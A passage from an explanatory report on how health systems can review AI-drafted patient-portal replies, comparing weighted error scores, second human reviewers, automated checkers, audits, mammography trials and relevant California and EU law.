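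Comparing harm requires weighting errors by severity. In *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models*, Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025) had 12 physicians grade 840 AI-written medical texts on four levels of risk. Text with no risk needs no expert review. Review is optional at low risk and required at moderate risk, and an expert has to rewrite high-risk text. The table, whose numbers are invented, gives low, moderate and high risk weights of 1, 10 and 100.

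| Errors per 1,000 messages | Written unaided | AI draft with one reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk (weight 1) | 40 | 20 |
| Moderate risk (weight 10) | 8 | 6 |
| High risk (weight 100) | 0.5 | 1 |
| All errors, unweighted | 48.5 | 27 |
| Weighted score | 170 | 180 |

The AI-assisted messages contain far fewer errors but score worse, because they contain twice as many high-risk ones. With a weight of 50 for high-risk errors, the AI-assisted messages would score better, at 130 compared with 145. The weights are value judgements, so clinicians and patients should agree on them before anyone sees the results. The health system also needs a separate limit for high-risk errors, because otherwise avoiding 100 trivial mistakes could offset an insulin overdose in the score.

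Clinicians may use drafts mainly for easy messages, so a fair comparison would require the software to withhold drafts for a random half of messages for a few weeks. Experts would then score each reply without knowing whether the clinician had seen a draft.

The comparison needs many replies. If 3% of replies in both groups contain a moderate-risk or high-risk error, the team would need about 1,100 replies in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out an increase of two percentage points. It would need about 12,700 in each group to rule out an increase from 3% to 3.6%. High-risk errors are rarer, so even if experts found none in 3,000 replies, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 1,000. Most health systems will have to estimate this rate by multiplying the rate of high-risk errors in unreviewed drafts by the miss rate from a test with planted errors.

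### Four arrangements compared

The next table uses the cost example of 10,000 drafts a month. In that example, one reviewer leaves 333 potentially harmful errors, and a one-minute second review catches between a sixth and a third of them.

The other rows depend on further assumptions. A fifth of the drafts count as high-risk and contain 60% of the errors the first reviewer missed. The automated checker flags a fifth of replies, and a clinician spends a minute on each flag, which fixes 20% to 40% of the missed errors. For the audit, two experts each spend three minutes on each of 200 messages that clinicians have already sent. The costs exclude arbitration, software licences and training.

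| Arrangement | Harmful errors sent | Added cost a month | Cost per error averted | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people on every draft | 222 to 278 | $20,000 | $180 to $360 | Every reply waits for a second person |
| Two people on high-risk drafts | 267 to 300 | $4,000 | $60 to $120 | One reply in five waits |
| One person and an automated checker | 200 to 267 | About $4,000 | $30 to $60 | Seconds, or about a minute after a flag |
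| One person and sampled audits | 333 at first | $2,400 | None averted directly | None |

On these assumptions, the checker is the cheapest way to prevent an error. But the 20% to 40% is a guess, because nobody seems to have measured what share of the errors clinicians miss they would fix after software flagged them. If clinicians dismissed most of the correct flags, the checker could easily cost more per error prevented than a second human reviewer.

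The audit would find about seven harmful errors a month, but only after patients could have read the messages. It is still worth doing because it shows whether the other arrangements are necessary and which errors they need to catch.

### Selecting high-risk messages

Three kinds of message are obvious candidates for a second reviewer:

- new or worsening symptoms
- starting, stopping or changing the dose of a medicine
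- urgent or unexpected test results

The selection rule has to cover the draft as well as the patient's message, because a draft can recommend a new medicine when the patient asked only about diet. It also has to cover the whole message, because software that sorts by subject line would class a refill request as routine even if it mentioned chest tightness in its body.

Even a careful rule will miss some errors. Of the four faulty drafts in the portal experiment, the rule would cover the two about a child's ketoacidosis and a possible blood clot, because both involve new symptoms. It probably would not cover the draft with outdated vaccination advice, and it would cover the one with a misspelled medicine only if the message involved a change in treatment.

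No published figure seems to exist for how often such rules miss a dangerous draft. The nearest evidence comes from breast screening, where software can score mammograms from 1 to 10. In a Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the newer version of the software gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists found at screening, but to only 44.5% of interval cancers, which appeared after a clear result. A rule that sent only top-scoring mammograms to a second reader would miss more than half of the interval cancers, which include the ones a second reader most needs to see.

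The same could happen with messages. A rule might select nearly all the drafts with obvious dangers, which the first reviewer would catch anyway, but few with subtle ones. So the team should test the rule on errors that single reviewers missed.

In the earlier calculation, which assumed one dangerous error per 1,000 drafts, having a second, independent reviewer check every draft cost $9,000 for each dangerous error averted. Having that reviewer check only a selected fifth of drafts lowers the cost to $2,250 if the selection includes 80% of the dangerous errors the first reviewer missed, or $4,000 if it includes 45%. Selection still saves money at 45%, but the second reviewer never sees the other 55% of those errors.

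Experts can check what the rule misses in live work by reading a random sample of the drafts it did not select. If they read 600 and find no dangerous errors, the rate among unselected drafts could still be as high as 5 per 1,000, or 40 dangerous drafts a month if 8,000 go unselected.

### When half the messages look risky

A broad definition of risk can make selective review almost as expensive as reviewing everything. *Language-Level Safety Risk in AI-Generated Patient-Facing Messages* (Tallman, 2026) describes a simulation in which one psychiatric nurse practitioner read 200 messages written by GPT-4 and flagged 102 (51%) for risky wording, such as false reassurance, invented statistics or diagnoses that the messages should not have included.

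If a health system sent the same share of its drafts, 51%, to a second person, the monthly cost in the example would be about $10,200. But that figure of 51% is one person's judgement of simulated messages, not an error rate. The study had no second reviewer, so it cannot show whether a colleague would have flagged the same messages.

The reported results also contradict each other. The nurse practitioner allowed 149 messages to proceed, although only 98 had no flag. Tallman classes 80 messages as severe enough to need blocking or rewriting, yet lists only 20 as blocked and 20 as rewritten. Another 11 went to a clinician for review. If the health system gave a second review only to messages that were blocked, rewritten or sent to a clinician, it would review 25.5% of drafts twice instead of 51%, which would halve the cost of second reviews. A pilot with two reviewers and written definitions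 would give a better estimate of the workload.

### Automated checkers for portal drafts

*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes an error checker built at Stanford. The checker retrieves up to five earlier replies that clinicians wrote to similar messages, then uses a language model to look for errors in the new draft. The earlier replies help the model identify what a local clinician would normally include.

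The team compared the checker with one physician on 100 messages. The physician found errors in 57 drafts and the checker flagged 36, so the checker passed at least 21 drafts that the physician considered faulty. Half of the 100 came from messages that an automated check had already flagged, so the 57% error rate does not show how common errors are in ordinary drafts.

The checker did worse at naming specific errors. It identified 59 (58%) of the 102 that the physician recorded, and only 30 without the earlier replies. It also raised 75 flags that the physician did not, so only 44% of its flags matched the physician's. However, one physician is a weak reference standard, so some of the 75 flags may have been real errors.

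The checker also flagged communication problems in twice as many drafts as the physician did (32 vs. 16), but it flagged clinical reasoning problems in fewer (36 vs. 54). A health system could switch off flags about tone, which would save the clinician time without affecting safety much.

The checker flagged 307 of the 1,570 messages in the larger set, or about a fifth. The workload in the comparison of arrangements comes from this result.

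If clinicians see the software's flags before reading the draft, a draft without flags may look safe, which could make automation bias worse. It is probably better for the software to check the reply and show its concerns only after the clinician has finished editing. Checking then would also catch mistakes the clinician introduced.

### Detecting omissions

Fox and colleagues found that ordinary AI judges did little better than chance at scoring an incomplete note below the complete version. Asking a model whether anything is missing gives it nothing specific to look for. They had more success when a model first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether each one was in the note.

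They built two detectors this way. The first, which does everything in a single request to the model, flagged 36.9% of the notes that had an omission and falsely flagged 6.2% of complete notes. The second, which checks each fact separately, flagged 24.6% and falsely flagged 2.7%. The table applies these rates to 1,000 notes, 50 of which have an omission.

| | Omissions found | Omissions missed | False alarms |
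|---|---|---|---|
| Single request | 18 | 32 | 59 |
| Separate checks | 12 | 38 | 26 |

The single request costs about a tenth as much per note as the separate checks, but the separate checks identify the missing fact, so a clinician can resolve each flag faster. Both detectors fail when a fact missing from one part of the note still appears in another, and the settings that worked on the test notes did not work on notes from commercial scribes.

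A detector that works by listing facts from the source can also only catch omissions of those facts. For a portal reply, it could flag a draft that ignores the patient's chest tightness, but not the missing pregnancy question in the nausea case, because the patient never mentioned pregnancy.

### False alarms when errors are rare

Researchers have also compared automated checkers with people on radiology reports. *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on 200 reports, half of which contained errors. The model detected 83% of the errors, with a false-positive rate of 3%. Senior radiologists detected 78% on average and junior radiologists 80%.

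These results would look worse on an ordinary set of reports, which has fewer errors. If 10 of 1,000 reports contained one error each, the same model would find about 8 of the errors and raise about 30 false alarms. Although the model would be just as accurate as before, nearly four in five of its flags would be wrong.

*Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model* (2026) tested a way to reduce such false alarms, using 1,000 real reports. The simplest version used one prompt. The final version removed irrelevant text, listed possible errors and then examined each one again. This cut the number of reports flagged for human review from 192 to 88, while the number with confirmed errors rose slightly, from 12 to 14. Even so, 74 of the 88 flagged reports (84%) were false alarms.

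Human time made up nearly all the cost. Reviewing 88 flagged reports costs about $417, at one minute per report and a radiologist's pay of $284 an hour, while computing cost $5.57. The total comes to about $30 per error found, but reviewers looked only at flagged reports, so nobody knows how many errors the software missed.

In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, Shen, Wu and colleagues used software to check 800 real reports before their final review, and 56.5% of its flags were correct. The software found 117 true errors, so these reports contained far more errors to find than those in the other study. A checker may therefore be most useful where drafts are poor, and a health system that adopts a better drafting model should expect a larger share of false flags.

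These radiology tests used models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1, and newer models may do better. Before buying a checker, a health system should test it on the system's own messages, including final replies that clinicians have already corrected.

### AI in place of a mammogram reader

Breast screening offers the best evidence that software can take over part of a second reader's work. In the Swedish MASAI trial, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the mammograms went to a single reader. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI.

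The trial randomised 105,934 women. The table combines detection results from *Augmentation or erosion?* with the latest results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the screening correctly cleared.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
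|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading work fell by 44%. The trial aimed to rule out a rate of interval cancers more than 20% higher than with standard double reading. It met that aim, since the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates ran from 0.65 to 1.18. That interval includes 1, so the lower observed rate could be due to chance. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

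In the MASAI trial, two radiologists still read the riskiest images. The ScreenTrustCAD trial tested replacing one of the two entirely with AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with a confidence interval from no difference to 9% more. The radiologists did not see the AI's results before giving their own (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*), so ScreenTrustCAD was closer to independent double review than MASAI was.

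The results may not carry over to messages. Mammogram software looks for one disease in an image that both readers can see in full, and developers can test it against biopsies and later diagnoses. A message can go wrong in many ways, important information may be missing from it, and often nobody learns what happened to the patient. Mammogram software also does not create the image it checks, whereas a language model that checks a draft may miss the same kinds of errors as the model that wrote it. A model from another company might help, but the health system would need to measure how often both models fail on the same draft.

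Clinicians may also fail to act on good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A checker could likewise assess a draft correctly without changing the reply.

### What the law requires

California's AB 3030, a 2024 law, requires clinics and hospitals to tell patients when generative AI wrote a message about their clinical information and to explain how to reach a person. Under the text published by FindLaw, this does not apply if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message. One reviewer is enough for the exemption, but approving a draft without reading it does not qualify.

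Another California law, AB 1979, takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*, healthcare organisations must take reasonable steps to let licensed staff keep their independent professional judgement when AI informs a patient's care. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), which covers the July version of the bill, describes a ban on AI independently performing clinical work that requires a licence. Sending an AI reply about a new symptom without involving a clinician would therefore probably be illegal, but the analysis mentions no duty to have a second reviewer.

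The European Union's AI Act requires two human reviewers only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces. Under Article 14(5), as reproduced by Blue Note Logic, nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

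The rule does not apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the obligations for this group of high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027.

None of these laws requires double review of clinical messages. California doctors must still meet the standard of care, which is the care that reasonably careful doctors would provide in the same circumstances. A health system that knows its reviewers miss most dangerous errors would therefore be unwise to treat the AB 3030 exemption as proof that its process is safe.

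### A decision table

If one reviewer already meets the safety threshold for a kind of message, sampled audits are enough. The table gives a suggested starting point for services that have not met the threshold or have not yet measured their errors.

| Message or situation | Arrangement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Possible emergency | A clinician contacts the patient immediately | Waiting could do more harm than a flawed reply |
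| New symptom, medicine change or urgent result | Two people review independently, or a clinician writes the reply from scratch | A missed error could be serious |
| Other clinical questions, such as a routine refill | One person, then an automated checker that has passed a local test | There are too many messages for a second person to read |
| Scheduling and paperwork | One person, with sampled audits | Few errors could cause harm |
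| Discharge summary | One clinician and a checker, with a pharmacist for medicine changes | The text is long, and medicines are a common source of disagreement |
| High-risk message when no second person is free | A clinician writes the reply from scratch | A rushed second check may add nothing |

Writing replies from scratch is a real alternative only if the clinician's own replies meet the threshold. If they don't, removing the AI won't solve the health system's problem.

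### When to tighten or stop the scheme

The health system should set its rules for changing the scheme before the scheme starts, because people who have built a review system will find reasons to keep it. One trigger could be the number of harmful errors found in a monthly audit of 200 messages. In the cost example, a service with one reviewer would expect about seven. The count would reach 12 or more by chance in about one month in 25, but in about two months in three if the true error rate doubled.

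| What the team finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| A high-risk error has reached a patient | Contacts the patient, searches for similar errors and pauses drafts for that kind of message until it knows the cause |
| The audit finds 12 or more harmful errors | Audits another 200 messages immediately, and extends the second review if the result is similar |
| Experts find a dangerous error among unselected drafts | Widens the selection rule and tests it again |
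| Pairs miss nearly as many planted errors as single reviewers | Restores independence and retests, then ends the double review if nothing improves |
| Clinicians dismiss almost every flag from the checker | Has experts judge a sample of the dismissed flags, then adjusts the software or retrains staff |
| The vendor changes the model, or the hospital changes the prompt | Repeats the test with planted errors before relying on earlier results |
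| Patients with urgent messages wait longer | Removes the second review from those messages or adds staff |

A second review should also end if it no longer catches enough errors to justify its cost. At $4,000 a month, it has to catch at least 19 errors a month when each uncorrected error causes $215 of damage on average. Fewer would be enough if they were more dangerous than average. The team should look at several months together before ending the review, and continue the audits afterward in case the errors return.
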